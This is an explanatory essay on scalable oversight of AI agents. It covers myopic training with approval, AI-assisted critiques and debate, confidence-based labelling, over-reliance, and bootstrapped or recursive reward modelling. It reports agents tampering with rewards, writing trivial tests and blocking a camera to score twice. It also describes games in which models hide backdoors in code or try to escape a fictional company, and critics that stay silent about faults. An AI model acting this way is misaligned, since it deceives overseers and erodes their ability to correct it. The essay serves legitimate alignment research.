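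The approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned from the true rewards, so the overseer was never ignorant or mistaken. Training took about 100 million steps, and a person rating one action per second without a break would need more than three years to rate that many. People might also find it hard to rate actions whose results they never see. Decoupling removes what the agent gains by interfering with ratings, but an overseer who can't recognise plagiarism will still approve a copied picture.

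### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The agents that received approval for the actions they carried out still tampered, but only when they came across a block on the way to the apples. They didn't go looking for one, because an action earned no approval for the opportunities it created later. Farquhar and colleagues built a training method on this effect, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

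Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA adjusts it to maximise

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

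Suppose the office agent writes a checklist and then does the work, and the overseer marks the work against the checklist. She rates a thorough checklist 0.9 and an easy one 0.6. The work will score 0.5 against the thorough checklist and 1.0 against the easy one. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two scores, so it reinforces the easy checklist (1.6) over the thorough one (1.4). MONA uses only the checklist's own rating, so it reinforces the thorough one. This works as long as the overseer prefers the better checklist, even if she doesn't notice that an easy one would make the later marks worthless.

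Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the present reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The result depends on the overseer giving her approval without seeing what the action led to, and under the labelling rule she also judges by foresight. When approval depended on outcomes, the agents could again learn to exploit their rewards over several steps.

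In the programming task, MONA prevented the trivial tests. Its agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary one but scored much better on the unseen tests, so a developer choosing between them by measured reward would have kept the worse one. MONA also stopped the agent from encoding nationality in the loan applications. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't. Better foresight from the overseer produced better agents, but even noisy foresight could work well.

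The drawback of MONA is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards how good it was. An overseer who rated moves in advance would have trained the program not to play it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But in office work, a strange plan that earns high marks may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the marking, and the overseer often can't tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant plans to avoid those that exploit flaws. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, because they thought those systems couldn't yet do enough harm to justify this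 loss.

MONA also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to make a single action look better than it is. For example, a chat model can flatter its user in one reply, and an agent can copy a woodcut in one picture. Letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer rates it can make this problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to combine MONA with methods that help the overseer judge individual actions.

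## Using an AI assistant to improve the overseer's labels

In *assisted labelling*, an AI assistant helps the overseer label individual actions. It can explain a command she doesn't understand, find the one bad step among hundreds, or label the routine actions so that she has more time for the rest. The assistant also makes mistakes, and if the overseer adopts them, the agent learns them from her labels.

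### Four kinds of help with one transcript

Suppose the office agent does the same job as before, but it archives the old contracts and creates the open link to the invoices by typing a command that the overseer can't read.

In a *critique*, the assistant points to a suspect step and describes the fault. Here it would report that action 42 lets anyone with the link read the invoices, although the employee named only the auditor. A good critique gives the overseer something she can check. She still can't read the command, but she can open the file's sharing settings and see who has access. *CUADebug* (2026) uses a model in a similar way for agents that operate computers. The model gets an index of the agent's steps, picks the suspicious ones and compares the screen before and after each. It looks for errors, repeated actions, steps that follow a failure and the last step of a failed task.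 Those cues help to explain why a task failed, but they might miss the office agent's command, which worked at the first attempt. An assistant that looks for violations also needs the labelling rule.

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts. One argues that the link is unacceptable because it gives access to people the request didn't cover. The other argues that it is acceptable because only the auditor received the email. That is true of the email, but the firm's rule is about who has access, so the overseer should reject the second argument.

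The assistant can also label the actions it is sure about and leave the others to the overseer. It would mark the forty photograph deletions acceptable, and she would spend her time on the command. This saves the most work, but if the assistant is wrongly sure that the command is harmless, she never sees it.

Finally, several specialists can each reject a transcript for errors in their own field, even though none of them can approve the whole transcript alone. The firm's computer administrator can reject the command, a lawyer can check whether the archive meets the rules on keeping contracts, and an accountant can check that these are the March invoices.

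### Critiques and invented flaws

OpenAI ran the early experiments on critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. The half who saw up to eight critiques from a language model found about 50% more flaws than the half who worked alone, in roughly the same time.

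People who see a list of criticisms may accept bad ones. To check for this, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in a summary. Readers with the assistant's help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted readers', so the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the rest.

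Before asking people to list flaws, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried a task closer to labelling. People chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers compared each choice with the joint judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved the choices. The model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance, and the researchers dropped the task because measuring any effect took too much labelling.

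McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the list, but they didn't know which balance between missed bugs and false ones would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited the critic's list contributed mainly by removing many of the false bugs. The edited lists were more thorough than the ones contractors wrote alone, but no more thorough than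 the critic's, and they still contained more false bugs than the contractors' own lists.

The critic also checked ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem and a second person saw the critique while reviewing the answer, that person substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% of "flawless" answers reviewed without critiques. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a wrong critique. But it is good evidence that a critic can choose which labels to recheck, which developers need when violations are rare.

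Both experiments used short texts rather than agent transcripts, and neither team tested whether training a model on the improved judgements made it behave better. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which harm training more than random errors do.

### When more catches justify more false alarms

Suppose the office agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are unacceptable. The overseer, working alone, catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 acceptable actions. With an assistant that points out suspect steps, she catches 80% of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones.

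| Overseer | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 120 | 80 | 490 | 20% |
| Assisted | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |

The assistant catches 40 more violations but raises 490 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra catch. Using it is worthwhile if a missed violation does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed violation easily does that much harm when a blocker is guarding the only copies of signed contracts. The ratio is often lower when labels go straight into training, because false alarms then teach the agent to over-refuse.

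The ratio depends heavily on how common violations are. If a share v of all actions is unacceptable, the number of extra false alarms per extra catch is

0.05 × (1 − v) / (0.20 × v).

This is 2.25 at v = 10%, 12.25 at 2%, and about 250 at 0.1%. An assistant that seems worth using on transcripts full of planted hazards may not be worth using in ordinary work.

A second check of the flags can remove most of the false alarms that the assistant adds. Suppose a second overseer checks every flagged action against the drive's own settings, confirms 95% of the real violations and clears 90% of the false alarms. Then 114 violations and 49 false alarms remain without the assistant, and 152 violations and 98 false alarms remain with it. The assistant therefore adds only about 1.3 false alarms for each extra violation caught, though the second overseer has to check 530 more actions. For most training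 data, the extra catches are worth the added false alarms and checking.

Some of the improvement may also come from the overseer flagging more readily, which would catch more violations even without an assistant. The standard statistical model of such judgements treats her suspicion as a bell curve, with a higher average for violations than for acceptable actions. On that model, an overseer who catches 60% of violations while wrongly flagging 5% of acceptable actions would catch about 73% if she wrongly flagged 10%. That is 146 violations, so only 14 of the 40 extra catches would come from better judgement. Before paying for an assistant, the firm should test the effect of telling the overseer to flag more.

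### Hearing both sides

Debate might reduce invented flaws, because an opponent can expose them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate labels. It measured the labels as possible training rewards but did not train a model on them. One copy of a strong AI model answered a programming problem or a grid puzzle and defended its answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the answer and the first copy's defence of it.

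The researchers scored the judge by averaging its F1 for correct answers and its F1 for incorrect ones. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the claims itself:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Correct verdicts with the judge's own checks, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
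| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The critics in those pairs were no better than their judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to be sure that whether debate works depends on these two things, but it makes sense that they would matter for human overseers too. A critic adds little if the overseer can already recognise a bad deletion as well as it can, and she can't tell its good critiques from its bad ones unless she checks its claims.

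Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For an overseer's labels, that would mean fewer missed violations with little increase in false alarms. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so a developer could save most of the expense by asking for one critique.

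Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer. A critic that had to oppose every action would also argue against the forty harmless photograph deletions, and its best arguments would be persuasive but wrong.

### Letting the AI label what it is sure of

The most detailed study with human labellers is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers written by Gemini models, each with a careful reference label of accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it fifty times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence.

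The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

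The researchers then compared ten conditions on the uncertain sentences, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. Some people saw only the AI's web searches, others also saw the quotations it had selected, and others saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence as well. In one condition, the AI argued for both verdicts. People's overall accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the searches and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

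When people voted with this help on the uncertain sentences and the AI labelled the rest, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the rise, since many of the people had done the task before. In a later round, people who had practised and worked alone scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, so it might do a little worse on new ones.

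Dividing the work by confidence also leaves some errors unchecked. At 91.3% accuracy, about 168 sentences still had the wrong label, and no person looked at roughly 125 of these because the AI had labelled them with high confidence. Confidence in this system means that fifty runs agreed, but a model with a consistent misconception will give the same wrong label in every run. If the office assistant always takes a certain sharing command to be private, it will confidently approve every open link that the agent creates with that command. The overseer should therefore read a random sample of the confident labels as well as the doubtful cases.

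### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some transcripts are beyond any one person's ability to judge. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proposed a way to use specialists who know only that an answer is wrong. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

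The method applies to questions with K possible answers, exactly one of them right. For each question, the researchers pick one of K specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. Usually it doesn't, which rules out one option. Let q be the share of these cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The AI's accuracy is then, on average,

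A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Suppose an assistant correctly names which of the office rule's five requirements a violation broke 80% of the time. When it is wrong, it has a one-in-four chance of naming the requirement the specialist ruled out, because each of the four wrong requirements is equally likely to be the one ruled out. It therefore avoids that requirement in 95% of all cases, and the formula gives 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.80.

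A specialist's answer carries less information than a full label, so the firm needs 1 + (K − 2)/A answers, or 4.75 in this example, to match the precision of one full label. Errors also grow, because if specialists' mistakes shift q by one percentage point, the estimate of A shifts by four percentage points.

The formula doesn't help with the verdict itself, because with only two labels, ruling out "acceptable" is the same as marking the action unacceptable. The firm could give each specialist a veto, but false alarms would then add up. If five specialists each wrongly reject 2% of acceptable transcripts, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject nearly 10% of those transcripts.

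Yin and colleagues tested their estimates on multiple-choice questions and used the answer keys to simulate the specialists, so the simulated specialists were never mistaken or unsure. On medical exam questions, 300 of their rulings gave an average estimate of 92.67%, almost exactly the 92.66% from the full answer key. The estimates were much less stable for company reports from 16 industries. The rulings alone gave an average of 10.8%, with a typical error of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%, with a typical error of about 7 points. Combining the two gave 18.0% and a slightly smaller error than ordinary labels alone.

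They also used the estimates to choose between automatically generated arrangements of language models, and the chosen ones beat hand-designed arrangements on three sets of questions. Choosing between arrangements is a much weaker kind of training than changing an agent's weights. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the estimates from the effect of automatic search, which might have beaten the hand-designed arrangements with any reasonable score.

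### Over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means trusting the assistant when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured it by splitting the uncertain sentences according to whether the assistant's verdict was right. When the verdict was right, people who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the same help made people significantly less accurate than those working alone, which roughly cancelled out the gains.

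Showing people the AI's searches and quotations without its verdict helped less when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 79.3%. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this material and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People had to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations were often useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Debate also avoided over-reliance, but people who saw a debate did no better than people working alone, even when the AI's verdict was right. They had about twice as much to read as people in the next longest condition, and may have ignored much of it.

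For the office agent, the assistant could show the overseer the relevant step, the file's sharing settings and the requirement that might apply, and let her choose the label. She could also record her label before seeing the assistant's opinion, which would make it easier to measure how often that opinion changes her mind and in which direction.

None of these experiments with critiques, debate, confidence or specialists used transcripts of agents at work. Two recent studies of people did, but they tested ways of displaying an agent's work rather than an AI's criticism of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One person believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a display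 that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the display that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *From Review to Reuse*. They turned an agent's finished work into a graph of its steps and showed it to 20 people who regularly used AI agents. Participants were better at finding errors with the graph than when they had the prompt but no graph, and they succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Both studies are small, but they suggest that a clear account of the agent's work is most useful when it leads the overseer to check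 other evidence, such as the cart or the sharing settings.

### Persuasive but wrong critiques

An overseer can read a critique carefully and still be misled. Suppose the assistant claims that the contracts archive deletes its contents after ninety days. The claim is specific and refers to a real step, but it is false. Unless the overseer checks the archive's settings, she will mark a good decision unacceptable. A false reassurance, such as a claim that the open link works only for the auditor, leads her to miss a violation.

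Training can make this worse. If developers reward the assistant whenever the overseer finds its critiques helpful, it can learn to write critiques that only sound convincing, just as agents learn to produce work that only looks acceptable. McAleese and colleagues reduced the problem by having the contractor who inserted a bug also rate the critiques of that code. The contractor knew what the bug was, and so could recognise a critique that sounded good but missed it. They also asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse.

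A firm can train the assistant by planting violations in its own transcripts, for example by adding an unauthorised recipient or removing the step in which the agent checked the backup. It should also include unaltered transcripts and penalise the assistant for inventing violations in them. Otherwise the assistant may learn to report a violation in every transcript.

### An assistant with the agent's blind spots

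The easiest assistant to obtain is often another copy of the agent's model. It can be useful because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the answer, and it helped three of the five judges. But when critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one. A second copy is more likely to catch a careless mistake than a misconception that both copies share.

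Suppose the overseer misses 40% of 200 violations, the assistant misses 20%, and an action is flagged when either of them flags it. If their mistakes are independent, 8% of the violations, or 16, go unflagged. If the assistant misses only violations that the overseer also misses, 40 go unflagged. Training then pushes the agent towards these 40 because they still earn approval.

A model may also detect a flaw without explaining it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good summaries from bad ones with how well it could describe what was wrong with the bad ones. They found no clear sign that the gap shrinks as models get larger. Developers can therefore ask the assistant for a suspicion score as well as a critique, and give the overseer more time to review actions with high scores, even when the critique is weak.

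Using a different company's model as the assistant may help, but models trained on similar text probably make some of the same mistakes. It is safer to give the assistant information the agent didn't have, such as a list of everyone who can open each shared file. An ordinary program can produce that list, so a language model's misunderstanding of a command won't affect it.

### Testing the assistant before relying on it

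The firm should compare the overseer alone, the assistant alone and the two together on actions whose correct labels it knows. Those labels must come from a source other than the overseer or the assistant, such as violations the firm planted or the drive's records. The firm should randomly assign overseers to work with or without the assistant, and nobody should judge the same action twice. It should also count missed violations and false alarms separately, since overall accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare.

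The test needs plenty of cases in which the assistant is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% on those cases, the firm needs about 400 judgements from overseers who have the assistant's help and 400 from overseers who don't. A random sample would rarely contain enough of the assistant's mistakes, so the firm should first run the assistant alone and then select many of the cases it gets wrong. The firm should mix these with a larger number of cases the assistant gets right, or the overseers will notice that it is often wrong and trust it less than they would in ordinary work.

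Suppose the test gives the accuracies in the first two columns below. The other columns weight them by how often the assistant is wrong.

| Who labels | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Average if it is wrong on 10% | Average if it is wrong on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 70% | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| Assistant alone | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Both together | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60% |

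If the assistant is wrong on 10% of actions, its help raises the overseer's accuracy from 69% to 84%, but the assistant alone scores 90%. Its help also halves the overseer's accuracy on the actions it gets wrong. A firm that compared only the overseer's accuracy with and without help would miss both problems. It would do better to let the assistant label most actions and have overseers judge its doubtful cases, and a sample of the others, without seeing its verdict. This result is plausible, because a review of 106 experiments cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

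The last column represents an agent that has learned to act in situations where the assistant's judgement is poor. The assistant's help improved the labels at first but now makes them worse. The firm should therefore rerun the test on the agent's recent behaviour. It should also rerun the test when overseers gain experience, since practice removed the benefit of assistance for Jain and colleagues' labellers.

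An easier check can come first. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge, and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. With human overseers, the firm can plant a few false critiques and record whether anyone opens the sharing settings before agreeing with the critiques.

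## Improving the overseer and the agent together over many rounds

The overseer's assistant can be the previous version of the agent. An organisation would train one agent on labels the overseer can give unaided, then use that agent to help her label the work of a more capable one, which would then help her label the work of a third. Researchers call this bootstrapping. If it works, the overseer's ability rises along with the agent's, so her unaided judgement no longer sets a fixed limit on how good the agent's decisions can be.

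For example, the first office agent might only sort photographs and send invoices. Once it has learned how file sharing works, it can explain the typed commands that the overseer couldn't read. With its help, she labels the behaviour of a second agent, which manages the whole drive. The second agent later helps her label the behaviour of a third, which runs the firm's accounts.

On Arbital, Christiano suggests three ways for an agent to help with oversight. It could advise on how to define a better overseer, for instance by finding a gap in the labelling rule. It could also advise the overseer while she labels, or oversee its own successor. A mistake in the labelling rule spoils every label that depends on it, while bad advice during labelling may spoil only one. If the agent does all the labelling, no person sees its mistakes.

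Christiano expected this process to lead to a good outcome if simple overseers approve of moving to more capable ones and can recognise a real improvement. Recognising one may be hard, because an overseer who can't read commands might prefer an assistant that explains them confidently to one that explains them correctly.

### Concrete approval-directed agents

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure that he thought programmers could already write as code, although the learning systems of the time would have performed poorly. It uses two learning systems, A and B. Each time the agent has to act:

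1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the agent simply carries it out.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the agent carries out the action and B's payoff is 0.
3. If B does, the computer calls the overseer.
4. The overseer can start as many extra copies of the agent as she needs to look for faults in the proposal and weigh them up.
5. She gives A a payoff of +1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't. She gives B +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
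6. The agent drops the proposal, and A makes a new one.

The extra copies are more cautious than the original, because B can challenge everything they do. Suppose A proposes a command that archives the contracts, and B challenges it. The overseer asks a copy what the command does, and the copy answers that the command moves 212 files. If the command also deletes the originals, B can challenge that answer too. The overseer may need more copies to settle the second challenge, so a single hard case can take a lot of work.

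A learns only from proposals that the overseer scores, so training pushes it to make proposals that would score well under review. Proposals that B doesn't challenge don't enter A's training data, so A gains nothing by getting one past B. But A does gain if B challenges a bad proposal and the overseer approves it anyway.

B's payoff discourages it from objecting to everything. If p is the probability that the overseer will find a challenge appropriate, the expected payoff from challenging is

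p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is above 0 only when p is more than one half. B therefore learns to keep quiet about a fault that it has noticed but doesn't expect the overseer to recognise, even with help. It may also keep quiet about a 30% risk of destroying the only copy of a contract, unless the overseer counts a warning about such a risk as appropriate. Raising the payoff for a good challenge to +19 would make B speak up at any probability above 5%.

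The procedure saves the overseer a lot of time. If the agent takes 100,000 actions, B considers about 1,000 of them. If B challenges 5% of those, the overseer judges 50. But B also never considers 99% of the agent's catastrophic proposals, so the firm still needs a blocker.

Christiano's hopes for the procedure rested on three conditions. The agent has to be able to explain its actions nearly as well as it chooses them. With help from the extra copies, the overseer has to be able to judge a proposal as well as she could if she were as capable as they are. And A must not be able to find bad proposals that withstand all criticism. Running the procedure reveals some ways of deceiving the overseer, which she can then correct, but this doesn't help with an attack that does irreversible harm the first time. For example, B can rebut a false claim, but it can't help if A's proposal takes over the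 overseer's computer and registers her approval before she consults B.

An earlier version included a weaker program that filtered everything A and B showed the overseer. Christiano removed it after realising that A and B might communicate with the filter, so its weakness guaranteed nothing. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied bootstrapping.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar process. A reward model is a network that learns to predict the overseer's feedback, much like the label predictor in Safe RLHF. In round k, the overseer evaluates the work of agent Aₖ with help from the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁. The reward model learns from her evaluations and supplies the reward for training Aₖ.

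Each helper has a simpler and narrower job than the agent it helps to train. Suppose the agent writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give one piece of feedback would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the overseer can judge the helpers' work and train them in the same way as the agent.

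In Christiano's procedure, the overseer judges a proposed action before the agent takes it, and her helpers are copies of that agent. Leike and colleagues train the helpers specifically to check work, and the overseer judges the results of the agent's actions. Judging results allows the agent to find good strategies that nobody foresaw, but also to exploit its rewards over several steps, as Farquhar and colleagues' agents did.

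Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. A label answers such a question, so if the helper reports only "acceptable", the overseer has to work out the label herself to check it. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. A helper might answer "acceptable, because the sharing settings list only the auditor", and the overseer can check the settings.

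Leike and colleagues use logic to explain why a helper extends what the overseer can judge. Let φ(x) mean that the overseer accepts action x. Working alone, she can train an agent to solve problems of the form

∃x φ(x),

meaning "find an action that passes the check". With a helper that looks for objections, the problem becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning "find an action that passes the check whatever objection y the helper raises". Each further round adds another layer, and almost any statement that interests mathematicians has this form with a finite number of layers. The comparison assumes that the helper finds the best objection if there is one, which a trained network may not do.

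The list of checks also has to be complete. If no helper checks who can open each file, the next agent can do anything with file permissions. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent draw up the list and another look for omissions.

### How much more capable the overseer has to be

Bootstrapping is appealing partly because the overseer never has to judge an agent far more capable than she is. A long-term goal has to be right for everything the agent may later do, whereas an overseer who labels actions can correct mistakes as they appear. She may therefore only need to be slightly more capable than the current agent.

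But the new agent is more capable than the helper, and perhaps than the overseer. The claim therefore requires that the overseer and several helpers, given hours to think, together outdo an agent that acts in seconds. Such a team may be more capable in general and still lack the one fact it needs, like the overseer who has never seen the woodcut that the agent copied. A team of good helpers may also be less trustworthy than its members. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

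A small lead is also not enough if the agent searches for a long time. Suppose the team wrongly approves only one in 1,000 unacceptable actions. An agent that tries 10,000 different unacceptable actions during training will find about ten that the team approves, even if it isn't clever, and training will reinforce those ten.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on its lead. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They scored each side with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is L points above its opponent's, its chance of winning is

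1 / (1 + 10^(−L/400)).

A lead of 40 points gives the overseer a 56% chance of winning, and a 95% chance takes a lead of about 510 points. A slightly more capable overseer is therefore enough only if the game itself favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues compared the ratings in each game with the models' general ability, which they estimated from a public ranking called Chatbot Arena:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability |
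|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the secret killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does |

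Backdoor Code is the most worrying of these for the long run, although the overseer has the advantage when both sides are weak. More capable attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to detect. The result for Debate held on three of four sets of questions, and neither side improved much on the fourth.

### Errors that carry over between rounds

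In a single round, a bad label affects one agent. With bootstrapping, that agent helps to label its successor, so the successor may learn the same fault. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of leaving no serious fault in the agent. If the rounds are independent and nobody ever corrects a fault, the chance that ten rounds all go well is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each round is independently 95% reliable, the chance of getting through every round falls below one half after 14 rounds. To have a 95% chance of getting through ten rounds, each round would need to be 99.5% reliable.

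Using smaller steps makes each round easier but adds more rounds that can fail. Engels and colleagues analysed this trade-off for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that extra general ability improves both sides' play equally. Let D be the overseer's lead when both sides have the same general ability. With n equal steps, the overseer's lead in each step is D − 400/n, and every step has to succeed:

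| Overseer's lead at equal ability (D) | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 31% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 88% |

If the task gives the overseer no advantage, splitting the gap into small steps makes failure almost certain. With a large advantage, two steps are slightly better than one, and ten are worse.

Engels and colleagues used their measured ratings for four games and chose the best number of steps for each. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the final system grew stronger.

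These figures are not forecasts for real training. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results, without training any model under another's oversight. The models misbehaved because their instructions told them to, the escapes were role-play, and a person would often have spotted the backdoors. Like the 60% figure, the calculation also leaves out repairs.

Later rounds can recheck earlier ones. Christiano argues on Arbital that an approval-directed agent will look for flaws in its own design if its overseer wants it to. Leike and colleagues left it open whether errors accumulate, but suggested using several helpers or training agents to look for earlier mistakes and counteract them. Suppose a sound agent has a 5% chance of picking up a fault in each round, and each later round finds and repairs an existing fault with probability c. If f is the chance that the agent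 is faulty now, the chance after the next round is

0.05 × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × f.

If each later round catches half of the existing faults, the chance of having a sound agent settles at about 91%, however many rounds follow. If each catches only one in twenty, the chance after ten rounds is 67%, not much better than the 60% with no rechecking.

A high value of c requires a check that doesn't share the original mistake. An agent trained on labels that its predecessor helped produce has probably learned the predecessor's misconceptions, even if it is much more capable. The organisation must also be able to undo the fault, and the faulty agent must not be able to influence the check. Developers should test every new helper on transcripts with independently checked labels, and keep those transcripts out of training, or the helpers may learn the answers.

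In one recent case, correction worked but came after the damage. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common across its production models over time, although it could not identify a single cause of the behaviour. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope.

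### Whether the person improves or only the team

As the rounds go on, the overseer leaves a larger share of the checking to her helpers. The team's labels may improve even if her own judgement doesn't. Whether her judgement improves makes no difference while the helpers are right, but if they all make the same mistake, she may be the only one who could notice it.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, they measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months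 before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and a change in season or patient mix could also explain some of the fall.

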